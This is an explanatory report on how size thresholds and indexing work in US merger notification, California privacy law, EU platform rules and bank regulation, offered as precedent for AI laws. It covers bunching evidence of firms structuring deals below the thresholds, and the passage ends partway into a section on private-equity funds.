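# Size thresholds and indexing in merger, privacy, platform and bank regulation as precedents for AI law

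## What is a size threshold, and how can it fail?

A size threshold is a number, usually a count of users or an amount of money or assets, above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers use thresholds to exempt small firms and small deals from rules written for large ones. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires companies to notify the federal government before they close a merger above a certain size. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies to businesses above a certain revenue or number of consumers. US bank rules become stricter as a bank's total assets grow, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms with a very large audience.

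AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU now use size thresholds based on revenue, computing power, or both. These laws are too new to have much of a record, so the closest evidence of how well such thresholds work over time comes from older merger, privacy, platform and bank regulation.

Some laws set one size threshold, while others set several to create tiers, or bands of size, each with its own duties. *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a survey of bank thresholds for the US Congress, describes a long series of them. For example, a bank below $5 billion in assets could file simpler quarterly reports, while one above $10 billion came under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Most of these thresholds were static, meaning they stayed the same until lawmakers or regulators changed them. An indexed threshold moves by a formula tied to a published statistic, such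 as consumer prices.

### Why laws leave small actors out

Much of the case for exempting small firms rests on costs that do not shrink with the firm. Labonte and Perkins imagine a bank with 20 employees that has to hire another accountant because of a new rule. The hire would be a heavy burden for that bank, while a large bank already has whole departments of accountants.

In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), the law professor Bradford put the argument into a simple model. Complying with a rule costs a fixed amount, FC, plus an amount that rises with size at a rate *a*. The public benefit has no fixed part and rises with size at a rate *b*. The rule does more harm than good when FC + *a* × size is greater than *b* × size, which is true for every firm smaller than FC ÷ (*b* − *a*). Suppose the fixed cost is $500,000 a year, and each $1 million of a firm's revenue adds $2,000 of cost and $7,000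 of public benefit. The break-even size is then $500,000 ÷ ($7,000 − $2,000) = 100, or $100 million in revenue.

The evidence that small firms pay proportionally more for compliance is fairly good but mixed. Bradford cites an estimate that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60 percent more than larger firms. But firms surveyed about regulatory costs have a political reason to exaggerate. A 1986 study of pollution controls found no substantial economies of scale, perhaps because small firms already had exemptions.

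Regulators' time is limited too. If only a handful of small banks trade complex securities, a rule that covers every bank makes examiners check thousands of small banks for trading that almost none of them do.

Lawmakers also expect less harm from small actors, since the failure of one small bank does not endanger the financial system, but many small failures can add up to large losses. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, more than a thousand institutions failed, most of them small, and by one estimate taxpayers lost about $124 billion. Labonte and Perkins report that 438 of the 507 US banks that failed from 2008 through 2014 had less than $1 billion in assets, though this is partly because most banks are small. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds that exempt firms can cause an outsized share of harm because they are exempt and because the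 exemption draws harmful activity toward them.

Bradford replies that this kind of objection affects where the threshold should be, but not whether there should be one, because as long as there is a fixed cost, some firm is too small to be worth regulating. Kaplow disagrees, because in his model it can be best to exempt no firms, however high the compliance costs. Those costs also make firms produce less, which is a benefit where production itself does damage. Bradford qualifies his own conclusion once he accounts for the cost of running an exemption. The agency has to police the exemption as well as the rule, and firms spend money to get under the threshold. Both effects lower the best threshold, sometimes to zero.

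A single-number threshold is easy to see, and nobody needs a complex analysis to tell who falls under the rule. But the number often measures a proxy. Bradford would measure size along whatever dimension makes the rule more valuable, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or tons emitted for a pollution rule, and would use a proxy such as sales where direct measurement is expensive. A firm can change a proxy without changing what it stands for.

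### Gaming

A firm just below a threshold faces a jump in costs if it grows past it. Labonte and Perkins give the example of a bank with $9.9 billion in assets that would serve its customers best, and earn most, at $10.1 billion. Additional rules begin at $10 billion, so the bank may stay below that size and not make the extra loans. Setting the threshold at the right level does not remove this incentive. In the invented case above, a firm with exactly $100 million in revenue would pay $700,000 a year to comply and the public would gain $700,000, so society breaks even, but the firm would still save $700,000 a year by staying below the threshold.

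Gaming a threshold means arranging or reporting one's size to fall on the side with lighter rules. It takes three forms, which do different kinds of damage.

- **Staying smaller in fact.** The bank that turns borrowers away is doing this. The economy loses whatever the firm would have added, although Kaplow points out that the loss can be a benefit if the firm's output is harmful. In some of his cases firms have too little reason to shrink, not too much.
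- **Splitting or restructuring.** Here the business carries on as before and only its legal or financial shape changes. A buyer might acquire a company in two pieces, each below the notification line. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied US disclosure rules that start when a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, passes $25 million, $75 million or $700 million. Companies near those lines kept their float down mainly by financing themselves with debt in place of shares. Their operations did not change.
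- **Reporting a smaller figure.** A firm can choose a favorable counting method, leave something out, or send in nothing at all. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, looked at US charities near the income level at which they lose the right to file a short form with the tax authority. Some held their income below it. Others seem to have filed late or not at all, and that response was at least as important as the first.

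### How researchers detect it

Researchers cannot directly observe the size a firm would have chosen without the rule, so they look for bunching, which is an excess of firms or deals just below a threshold compared with a smooth distribution. The method began in tax research, and economists had started to apply it in other fields by the time Kleven reviewed it in *Bunching* (2016).

In the standard procedure, as Marx sets it out, the researcher first makes a histogram by sorting firms into narrow size bands and counting the firms in each. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the counts, using only bands well away from the threshold because firms near it may have moved. Extending the curve across the omitted bands gives an estimate of how many firms would have been there without the rule. Finally, the researcher adds up the surplus of actual firms over the curve just below the threshold,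 and the shortfall just above it. For the charities, Marx used bands $1,000 wide and nearly 265,000 observations, and left incomes from $80,000 to $130,000 out of the fit.

Take the invented rule again, with its line at $100 million in revenue. Suppose a researcher finds these numbers of firms:

| Revenue ($ million) | Expected from the curve | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–90 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
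| 90–95 | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| 95–100 | 48 | 75 | +27 |
| 100–105 | 45 | 24 | −21 |
| 105–110 | 42 | 36 | −6 |
| 110–115 | 39 | 36 | −3 |
| 115–120 | 37 | 37 | 0 |

There are 30 more firms than expected below the threshold and 30 fewer than expected above it, which is consistent with 30 firms limiting their size to stay below it. If the shortfall above the threshold had been 40, ten firms would be missing from the data altogether, perhaps because they had closed or, like Marx's charities, had not filed.

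Those 30 firms stay below the line because complying would cost them more than the profit they give up by staying small. Consider a firm that would reach $104 million if it grew freely and that earns ten cents of profit on each dollar of sales. Stopping just short of $100 million costs it about $400,000 a year, while crossing costs it $708,000 in compliance (the fixed $500,000 plus $2,000 per million dollars of sales), so it stays below. A firm with the same margin that could reach $112 million would give up $1.2 million by shrinking and save only $724,000, so it crosses. At this margin, a firm that could reach about $107 million is indifferent. At five cents on the dollar the indifferent firm is at nearly $115 million, and at twenty cents it is below $104 million. Because margins differ, the gap in the table tapers off and the band just above the line is not empty. Some firms also stay at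 sizes where they would clearly do better by moving, because they have not noticed or cannot adjust in time. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) uses the firms or people left in such positions to estimate how much of the response to a threshold these frictions hide.

Large banks are rarer than small ones, so somewhat more banks should fall just below any size threshold than just above it, even if none are avoiding it. Labonte and Perkins counted US banks near seven thresholds at the end of 2020 and found 160 within 5 percent below a threshold and 128 within 5 percent above. They offer this as a possible sign of avoidance but caution that other explanations exist. If the density of banks falls with the square of their size, a common rough pattern, the 288 banks would split about 151 to 137 without any avoidance. The surplus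 is then nine banks, which chance could produce. The count also combines thresholds that are costly to cross with trivial ones.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, offer a cleaner test. They found an excess of banks just below the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds that Congress set in 2010. They found no excess at the same figures before 2010, or at $20 billion or $40 billion, which are equally round but triggered none of that law's rules. Ewens and colleagues ran similar checks on public float, with similar results. Without such checks, a spike below a threshold could simply reflect a preference for round numbers.

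Researchers can also work backwards from the firm's choice to estimate what the rule costs it. If the indifferent firm would have had $107 million in revenue and earns ten cents on each dollar, the rule must cost it about $700,000. This estimate doesn't rely on surveys of firms, but it requires knowing what it costs them to move below the threshold. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* examined the $75 million float line and found only modest bunching, nearly all of it before 2010. The study took this as a reason to doubt that the rules are very burdensome, but acknowledged that the size of the bunching alone cannot establish their cost, because nobody observes what it costs a company to manage its float. Ewens and colleagues substituted a separate estimate of what it costs a company to carry too much debt, and put the total cost of the disclosure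 and governance rules at 4.1 percent of the median public company's market value. That figure is less certain than the bunching itself because it depends on the borrowed estimate.

### What bunching cannot show

An excess of 30 firms is a count of the firms that moved, not a measure of harm. A firm that shrinks to escape a pollution rule emits more per unit but makes fewer units, so its total emissions could rise or fall. With mergers, a large spike might consist entirely of harmless deals, while a barely visible one might include the only harmful deal.

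The method also cannot establish motive in a single case. Of the 75 firms in the band just below $100 million, 48 would have been there anyway, and a regulator cannot tell from the histogram which ones. Acting against a particular firm therefore requires documents or testimony.

The method also misses avoidance far from the threshold, which can be substantial. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, explain why with a model in which firms are either small or large. Suppose 10 percent of small firms become large each year and 10 percent of large firms become small. In the long run, half of all firms are large. If a rule deters one in five of the small firms that would have crossed the threshold, 8 percent grow each year instead of 10. The share of large firms then settles at 8 ÷ (8 + 10), or 44 percent. The rule stops only 2 percent of small firms from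 becoming large in any one year, but it eventually leaves 11 percent fewer large firms, and many of the missing firms would by then have been well past the threshold.

Their evidence comes from Finland, where from 1973 to 2009 firms with more than €50,500 of annual capital depreciation paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. They estimate that the rule reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18 percent, with the shortfall extending to firms more than eight times the threshold. The size distribution that the model predicted from data before the abolition closely matched the one that appeared afterward, which is an unusually good check on the estimate. However, the Finnish threshold had been in place for 36 years, and a newer one would have had less time to affect firm sizes. Marx gives a related warning about the standard method. If firms have limited their growth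 for years, there are also too few of them well above the threshold, so a curve fitted to those size bands starts from a distribution that the rule has already distorted.

### Drift

Thresholds can also fail through drift, even when no firm does anything unusual. Drift is a change in who is covered that comes from inflation, growth or the index rather than from a decision.

Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. If prices rise 3 percent a year, after 24 years a $100 million threshold is worth about $49 million in the original year's dollars, and the rule applies to firms about half as large as lawmakers intended. Because there are more small firms than large ones, more firms are also near the threshold and have a reason to find ways to stay below it.

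An index that grows faster than the industry can produce the opposite result. If the same threshold rises 5 percent a year while firms in the industry grow 3 percent, it reaches $265 million after 20 years. A firm that began with $140 million in revenue, well above the threshold, then has $253 million and is exempt, even though it has grown as fast as its competitors. Labonte and Perkins mention consumer prices, nominal GDP (a country's total output at current prices) and the industry's own assets as possible indexes for banks, and these can grow at quite different rates.

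Drift can happen quickly. During 2020, pandemic relief payments and nervous savers increased bank deposits, and the number of US banks with under $500 million in assets fell from 3,770 to 3,404, partly because of mergers. Regulators responded by letting banks that had under $10 billion in assets at the end of 2019 keep using their 2019 figure for many rules until January 2022.

### Two tests and four regimes

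Two questions apply to every threshold below: how well does it resist gaming, and how well does it resist drift? A threshold resists gaming better the more a firm must give up to get its measured size under the line, and the more likely the regulator is to notice. It resists drift if the same kinds of firms would still be above the line in ten years even if nobody decided to adjust it. A threshold can resist one well and the other badly.

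The table gives the main figures for each regime, with the bank row as of 2021. GNP (gross national product) is another measure of total output at current prices, and CPI is the consumer price index.

| Regime | What is measured | Original figure | Current figure | How it is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger notification (HSR Act) | Value of the deal | $15 million (1976); $50 million under a 2000 amendment | $133.9 million (2026) | Each year, with GNP |
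| California privacy law (CCPA) | Annual revenue, or number of consumers whose data the firm handles | $25 million; 50,000 consumers, households or devices (2018) | $26.625 million; 100,000 consumers or households | Revenue every two years, with CPI; the count only by new law |
| EU rules for very large platforms (DSA) | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million (2022) | 45 million | The European Commission can adjust it if the EU's population changes by 5 percent or more |
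| US bank tiers | Total assets | $10 billion and $50 billion (2010) | $10 billion; $100 billion for most of the stricter rules (2021) | Mostly static; Congress or regulators change it |

Firms supply all four measures themselves, but under different degrees of scrutiny. Banks report their assets every quarter to agencies that examine them. Merging companies negotiate the price of a deal with each other, and a platform counts its own users.

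## How has indexing to GNP moved the US merger-notification threshold?

Since 2005, a formula tied to GNP has reset the US merger-notification threshold every year. Even after adjusting for inflation, companies can now close considerably larger deals without notifying regulators than they could in 1976.

### What the Act requires

Before the HSR Act, companies could complete a harmful merger before the government had time to examine it. Courts were often unwilling to break up the merged company, so customers could go on paying higher prices even after the government had proved its case. This account comes from the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

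Under the Act, the buyer and the seller both file forms with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before closing. If either agency wants to investigate further, it sends a "second request" for documents, and the companies must wait until 30 days after they comply. A company that closes without notice can face penalties of more than $50,000 a day.

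The threshold determines which companies must give notice of a merger, but antitrust law applies to deals of every size. The agencies can sue over a small deal if they hear about it some other way, though they seldom do. Of the 18 deals they acted against in fiscal year 2025, companies had notified 16 under the Act.

### The two size tests

The Act measures the deal first and then, for medium-sized deals, the companies. The rules are in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the government's edition of the statute, and the current amounts are in the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026):

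- **$133.9 million or less:** no notice.
- **More than $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million:** notice only if the companies are also large enough. In general, one side must have at least $267.8 million in annual sales or total assets, and the other at least $26.8 million.
- **More than $535.5 million:** notice, whatever the size of the companies.

The Act exempts some deals of any size, such as purely passive investments in up to 10 percent of a company's shares.

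Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in annual sales agrees to pay $300 million for a software company with $20 million in assets and $60 million in sales. The price puts the deal in the middle band, where the size of the companies matters. The retailer passes the $267.8 million test. The software company's sales exceed $26.8 million, but at that level the Act counts sales only for manufacturers. For other targets it counts assets, and $20 million is too little, so the two companies can close the deal without notifying the government. They would have to notify if the target had $30 million in assets, if it were a manufacturer, or if the price were $540 million.

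The threshold applies to the total value of what the buyer would hold in the target after the deal, not just the latest purchase. An investor who already owns $100 million of a company's shares and buys $40 million more would hold $140 million, which is over the threshold.

### Static for 24 years

The original Act applied to a purchase that would leave the buyer with more than $15 million of the target's shares and assets, or at least 15 percent of them. An agency rule exempted some stakes of 15 percent or more that were worth $15 million or less. Regardless of the deal's size, the Act applied only if one company had at least $100 million in sales or assets and the other had at least $10 million.

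These dollar amounts did not change for 24 years, while consumer prices roughly tripled. By the start of 2001, $15 million bought what less than $5 million had bought in 1976, so the law reached much smaller deals than Congress had chosen to cover. Companies reported 1,529 deals in fiscal year 1991 and a record 4,926 in fiscal year 2000, according to the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2000* (2001). Inflation explains only part of that rise. The total value of reported deals grew about eightfold in seven years, to roughly $3 trillion, which suggests that a merger boom was the main cause.

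Congress changed the tests in an appropriations law in December 2000, and the new figures took effect in February 2001. The law raised the deal threshold to $50 million, dropped the 15 percent test, and made deals above $200 million notifiable even if one of the companies was very small (Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice, 2002). Congress also ordered yearly indexing, starting in fiscal year 2005.

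The new $50 million threshold was worth about $16 million in 1976 dollars, so the large nominal increase did little more than offset 24 years of inflation.

Congress left the company-size figures at $10 million and $100 million in 2001, and they stayed there until indexing began. By 2026 they had reached only $26.8 million and $267.8 million. If they had kept up with consumer prices since 1976, they would be about $57 million and $570 million. In constant dollars, the Act now exempts larger deals than it did at the start, but it reaches smaller companies in the middle band.

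### The formula

For the main threshold, the calculation is:

threshold = $50 million × (GNP for the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP for the year ending September 30, 2003)

The Federal Trade Commission (2005) made the first adjustment by rule, raising the threshold to $53.1 million. The next year's adjustment raised it to $56.7 million. The agency also inserted "as adjusted" after each indexed amount in its regulations (Mondaq, *Hart-Scott-Rodino Amendments*), so it does not have to rewrite them every January.

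FRED's *Gross National Product (GNP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*, a table on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site, puts GNP at an annual rate of $11,621 billion in the third quarter of 2003 and $31,116 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6776 times as much. Multiplying $50 million and $200 million by that ratio gives $133.9 million and $535.5 million, which both match the official notice. Averages over the four quarters of each fiscal year give $134.0 million and $536.1 million, so the FTC apparently compares third quarters.

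FRED's *Gross National Product (GNP)* lists a figure of $33,027 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The calculation based on that figure points to a threshold of about $142 million for 2027.

The formula can also lower the threshold, as it did after GNP fell about 3 percent between the third quarters of 2008 and 2009.

GNP grew by more than 10 percent between early 2001, when the $50 million threshold took effect, and the third quarter of 2003. The formula never makes up that growth because Congress chose a later base year. If indexing had started from 2001, the threshold in 2026 would be about $148 million.

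### What consumer prices would have given

Consumer prices have risen much more slowly than GNP, which also reflects real growth. The CPI averaged 56.9 in 1976 and 177.1 in 2001, and FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* gives 324.1 for December 2025. As a rough comparison from the law's base year, InflationData's *Historical Consumer Price Index (CPI-U) Data* shows that goods that cost $1.82 in 2003 cost $3.23 in 2025. These figures imply the following thresholds for 2026.

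| Starting point | If indexed to consumer prices | If indexed to GNP |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million in 1976 | $85 million | $245 million |
| $50 million in 2001 | $91 million | $148 million |
| $50 million in 2003 (the law's base year) | $89 million | $133.9 million (actual) |

The actual threshold is about 57 percent above the 1976 figure after adjusting for inflation, but only a little over half of what it would be if it had grown with the economy since then. The table can therefore be used to argue that the threshold is too high or that it is too low. The best index for a threshold depends on what the threshold is for, and may differ between mergers and banks.

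The difference between the indexes matters most for companies worth between $89 million and $133.9 million. A company worth $60 million in 2003 was above the threshold, so a buyer might have had to give notice. If its value had since risen as fast as consumer prices, it would now be worth about $106 million, and a buyer could close without notice.

Companies don't have to report deals in that gap, so nobody counts them, but the deals just above the threshold allow a rough estimate. In fiscal year 2025, companies notified 61 deals between the threshold and $150 million, or about 25 for every $10 million of deal size. They notified 286 between $150 million and $200 million, or about 57 for every $10 million. Avoidance may partly explain the lower rate in the first band. If deals are about as frequent in the gap as in these two bands, consumer-price indexing would add between 110 and 260 notifications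 a year, or 6 to 13 percent. The true number could be higher, since small deals are usually more common than large ones.

Few of those extra filings would lead to a full investigation. In 2025, the agencies sent second requests in about 1 percent of the deals below $200 million that were reported to them. At that rate, the extra filings would bring one to three more second requests a year.

Since a 2022 law, the boundaries between filing-fee tiers under the same Act have followed GNP, while the fees have followed consumer prices. By 2026 the boundaries had risen about 17 percent and the top fee about 9 percent, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million. Under the original schedule, the buyer in a $170 million deal owed $100,000. If that deal's value had grown with consumer prices, it would be about $186 million in 2026, which is in the lowest tier, where the fee is $35,000. The law adjusts fees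 only when prices rise by at least 1 percent, so the fee for each tier cannot fall.

### How many deals companies notify

The number of notified deals fell by 76 percent between fiscal years 2000 and 2002. There were 4,926 in 2000, 2,376 in 2001, when the new threshold applied for eight months, and 1,187 in 2002. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2002* attributes the fall both to the higher threshold and to a decline in mergers.

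The decline in mergers was large. The total value of notified deals fell from about $3 trillion to $565 billion over the same two years. Notifications fell by 3,739. If each of those had been a deal of $50 million or less, they would account for at most $187 billion of the lost value, so most of it must have come from large deals that would have needed notice under either threshold.

Second requests fell only by half, from 98 to 49, and the share of deals that received one rose from 2.1 to 4.3 percent. This is consistent with the higher threshold mostly removing deals the agencies would have let through anyway, but a change in the kinds of mergers companies attempted could have had the same effect.

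In fiscal year 2025, companies notified 2,006 deals, close to the usual level of the past decade except in 2021 and 2022, when notifications exceeded 3,000 a year. The mix has changed more than the total. Deals worth at least $1 billion rose from about 240 in 2016 (13.5 percent of the total) to 618 in 2025 (31.8 percent), while smaller deals fell from roughly 1,530 to 1,326. The rising threshold probably accounts for some of the decline in smaller deals, though growth in company values would also move deals from the smaller group into the larger one.

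### How good is the design?

The formula's main strength is that it updates the threshold without requiring a new decision each year. The FTC calculates the new figures from a public statistic, usually publishes them in January and applies them 30 days later. A company that wants a higher threshold gains nothing by lobbying the agency over the yearly adjustment, and inflation no longer widens the law's reach when Congress is busy with other matters, as it did before 2001.

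The GNP formula only multiplies the base figure that Congress chose. Each $1 million that Congress added to the threshold in 2001 adds nearly $2.7 million in 2026. If Congress had chosen $30 million, the threshold would now be about $80 million. Lobbying is therefore most valuable on the rare occasions when Congress reopens the base figure, and any mistake in that figure grows with GNP.

The agencies say they keep assessing whether the thresholds give them enough warning of harmful deals, but they have little power to act on what they find. The Act lets the FTC exempt further classes of deals that are unlikely to break the law, but does not let it lower the dollar figures.

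GNP also provides no information about which small deals do harm. In 2025 the agencies opened initial investigations into 7 of the 61 deals in the lowest size band, or 11.5 percent, compared with 9.7 percent of all deals. The numbers are small, and none of the seven investigations led to a second request, but the figures don't show the agencies' concern falling steadily as deal size falls toward the threshold.

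The number of competitors left in the market matters more. In fiscal year 2000 the Justice Department challenged Harsco's $89 million purchase of businesses from Pandrol Jackson because the two companies were the only makers of certain track-grinding machines. A deal at that price would need no notice today, though the same businesses might cost more now that consumer prices have nearly doubled. In a far smaller market, Roswell, New Mexico, the country's largest funeral chain already owned one funeral home and in 1994 bought the only other full-service one. The FTC alleged that prices rose afterward. The chain sold one of the two businesses only after the agency had investigated.

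## Do companies structure deals to stay below the merger threshold?

Some companies structure deals to stay below the merger threshold. From 2001 through 2019, about 40 percent more mergers than expected had a value just below the notification threshold, and the excess moved with the threshold each year. Other companies close deals worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars without notifying regulators. In some of these deals, the law's measures of size leave out much of what the buyer gets. In others, the buyer does not formally acquire a company.

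Many more deals go unreported simply because they are small. These deals show how much a company gains when it doesn't have to report a merger to the government.

### What changes when a deal needs no notice

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses the 2001 increase in the threshold as a natural experiment. It compares deals worth between $15 million and $50 million, which abruptly became exempt from reporting, with deals above $50 million, which companies still had to report. The sample covers more than 57,000 mergers over 18 years.

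Comparing newly exempt deals with larger ones removes influences that affect both groups, such as a stock market crash. Suppose that after 2001 the number of larger deals fell by 20 percent and the number of newly exempt deals fell by 5 percent. The estimated effect of the exemption would be the difference, 15 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the exemption, which is not certain when one of them includes the largest mergers in the country.

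Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply. Other mergers of the same size did not rise in the same way, as they would have in a general recovery of small deals. Wollmann concludes that nearly all of the increase came from companies responding to weaker scrutiny, which means the old rule had been discouraging rivals from proposing mergers. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the change brought more than $50 billion of US output under more concentrated ownership within ten years.

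*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* studies the same reform by comparing industries that were more and less exposed to it. It also reports a shift toward deals between companies in the same industry and toward buyers who make repeated acquisitions. But recorded deals also shifted toward larger ones, and the pattern differed sharply between goods and services, so the response was less uniform than it appears in the national totals.

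Wollmann counts two companies as competitors if they share a four-digit industry code. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that these codes are far broader than real markets. Of 80 price-fixing indictments from 1970 to 1980, 52 involved a market no more than a hundredth the size of its industry code, so many of the "competitors" in the data may never have competed. Codes this broad should make mergers between competitors look more like other mergers, so they probably did not create the gap between the two. But because the codes are so broad, it is unclear how many of the extra mergers reduced competition.

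Stapp also points out that the government blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, too few to tell whether enforcement weakened. Wollmann explains in the online appendix to *Stealth Consolidation* (2018) that the numbers are so low because companies restructure most challenged mergers instead of abandoning them. A count of blocked deals therefore leaves out most of what the agencies do.

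### Dialysis clinics

In a later study, Wollmann examines only the dialysis industry, where he could observe both the local markets and the harm. Dialysis patients need several treatments a week, so they go to a clinic nearby. A town might have two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each, and one could buy the other in a deal far below the threshold. For most of the period studied, a company could buy a rival chain of a dozen clinics without notifying anyone.

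Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017, about half of them reportable. For each one, Wollmann calculated how much the purchase would raise concentration in the local market. The standard measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of all percentage market shares, so a merger raises it by 2 × the buyer's share × the target's share. If two of ten equal clinics merge, the increase is 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. If the only two clinics in a town are equal in size and merge, it is 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000.

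Among reportable purchases, the FTC almost never intervened when the increase in market concentration was small, but it required the buyer to give up the clinic in nearly 90 percent of the cases with the largest increases. It almost never intervened in exempt purchases, even when the buyer gained a local monopoly. Wollmann estimates that exemption cuts the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 percent, all else equal.

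Medicare sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete for patients mainly on quality of care. After exempt purchases that raised the concentration index by more than about 500 points, the survival rate fell from about 86 to 84 percent, which means the death rate rose by about one-seventh. The hospitalization rate rose from about 64 to 68 percent. These figures adjust for how sick the patients were. Outcomes had been stable before the purchases, which makes it less likely that buyers were choosing clinics already in decline.

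Wollmann then modeled the effect of requiring companies to report every dialysis merger in those years. The estimated benefit is $2.1 billion, mostly from deterring mergers between rivals, and the cost to the government is $10 million. The estimate excludes companies' filing costs. But there were roughly 2,000 exempt clinic purchases, so filing would have had to cost an average of about $1 million per clinic, between a fifth and a third of a clinic's value, to cancel the benefit.

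None of this requires a dialysis company to have manipulated anything. Its deals were exempt because clinics are cheap.

### Pricing a deal below the line

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) provides the best evidence of deliberate avoidance. It found 40 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold. Of every 140 deals in that range, about 40 would otherwise have had a different value or would not have happened.

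A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog under the same title describes three checks on this result. The excess shifts every year to the new threshold. It does not appear below the following year's threshold, which has no legal effect yet, or among hotel and real estate deals, which the law exempts regardless of size. A preference for round numbers could not produce this pattern, since the yearly thresholds are rarely round.

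A buyer and seller can lower the value of a deal because they have some freedom to decide what counts as the price. One tool is the earnout, a payment the buyer makes later if the business meets agreed targets. Suppose both sides think a company is worth about $140 million. The buyer pays $120 million at closing and promises up to $20 million more if sales reach a certain level. If the buyer values that promise at $13 million, the deal comes to $133 million and needs no notice under the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million. A regulator would find it hard to prove that the promise was worth $15 million, which would put the deal over the threshold.

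Earnouts are more common in the deals just below the threshold, and so are several terms that could compensate a seller for a lower price. The buyer is more likely to:

- keep the target's chief executive on after the deal, which also makes the earnout more likely to pay off;
- pay entirely in cash, which is less risky for the seller than shares;
- extend the insurance that protects the target's directors and officers;
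- accept a larger deductible before claiming damages if the seller's statements about the business turn out to be false.

Most of these deals involve a public company buying a private one, which has no market price to compare with the figure in the contract. They are also more likely to involve competitors, especially competitors in the same state or in a concentrated industry, and those are the mergers regulators would most want to know about.

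After such deals, gross margins and share values rose at both the buyers and their competitors. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient should take business from its rivals, whereas one that weakens competition lets all of them charge more. Investors might also bid up rivals because they expect them to be the next targets, so share prices alone can't establish that competition weakened. But retail data also suggest that it did. After one of these acquisitions, prices rose for the products that rivals had in common, compared with other products.

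To set manipulation aside, *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) studies targets whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Everyone can see their market value, so it is hard to pass off a $140 million company as a $133 million one. If harm appears only after manipulated deals, the problem is avoidance, but if it also appears after deals that are honestly below the threshold, the exemption itself is part of the problem.

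They found that exempt mergers led to less research spending, patenting and capital investment than reported ones, both at the buyers and at their competitors. Industry concentration increased, and the shares of both buyers and competitors earned higher returns. The merged companies may have done less research because they stopped duplicating work, but that would not explain why their competitors cut back too. The comparison is weaker evidence than a natural experiment because small public companies differ from large ones in other ways.

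### Assets that the accounts leave out

In medium-sized deals, the asset test for targets that are not manufacturers uses the target's latest regular balance sheet. US accounting rules keep most intangible assets that a company creates itself off that balance sheet. A firm that spends $90 million paying engineers to write a program usually records most of that as an expense, so the program appears in its accounts at little or no value. The software company in the earlier example could therefore sell for $300 million and still be too small to require notice.

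Nearly half of the deals reported from 2001 through 2019 were in this middle band, so the gap affects much of the Act's reach. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) measures the gap using records that companies produce after a merger, when accounting rules require the buyer to list the target's patents, brands and unfinished research at a value. The paper adds those values to the target's assets and checks whether the deal would have been reportable.

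Companies would report an estimated 263 more deals a year, compared with an average of about 1,540 in that period. Second requests would rise by about 10 percent. The missing deals are almost the same size as the reported ones but contain 50 percent more intangible assets.

The consequences resemble those of deals priced just below the threshold. Buyers' markups rose within a year of an unreported deal and stayed higher for at least two years, mainly where the companies' products overlapped. Buyers also paid premiums about 12 percent higher than in reported deals, which is consistent with their expecting extra profit. In the pharmaceutical industry, unreported deals were more than three times as likely to combine overlapping drug projects, and the buyers were roughly 40 percent more likely to discontinue the acquired project.

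Most of these companies probably did nothing to make themselves look smaller, since a software startup has few physical assets regardless of antitrust law. In 2007, an FTC representative agreed with a company's lawyer that intangibles should be left out of the calculation, even though including them would have made the deal reportable.

One episode does suggest that some buyers pay attention to the threshold. Accounting authorities announced a standard that would put leases on company balance sheets, making many targets look larger. Between the announcement and the date the standard took effect, the share of deals that went unreported rose by 50 percent. Apparently some companies closed early to avoid a review. They had good reason, since an in-depth review, known as a second request, typically lasts six months and costs $2 million to $9 million.

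If Congress or the FTC counted intangibles at the price the buyer pays, the agencies would see about 90 more deals between direct competitors each year. Kepler, McClure and Stewart estimate that this would cost 2.6 to 3.5 percent of the annual antitrust enforcement budget and prevent 23 of those deals. A buyer and seller could still argue over the valuation, but they have to agree on one for the buyer's accounts anyway.

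### Ownership split among funds

A private-equity firm raises money from investors, buys companies with it and manages them until it can sell them. It often buys a single company through several investment funds. The firm runs all of the funds, but under the Act, control of a company depends on who owns it, not who manages it.

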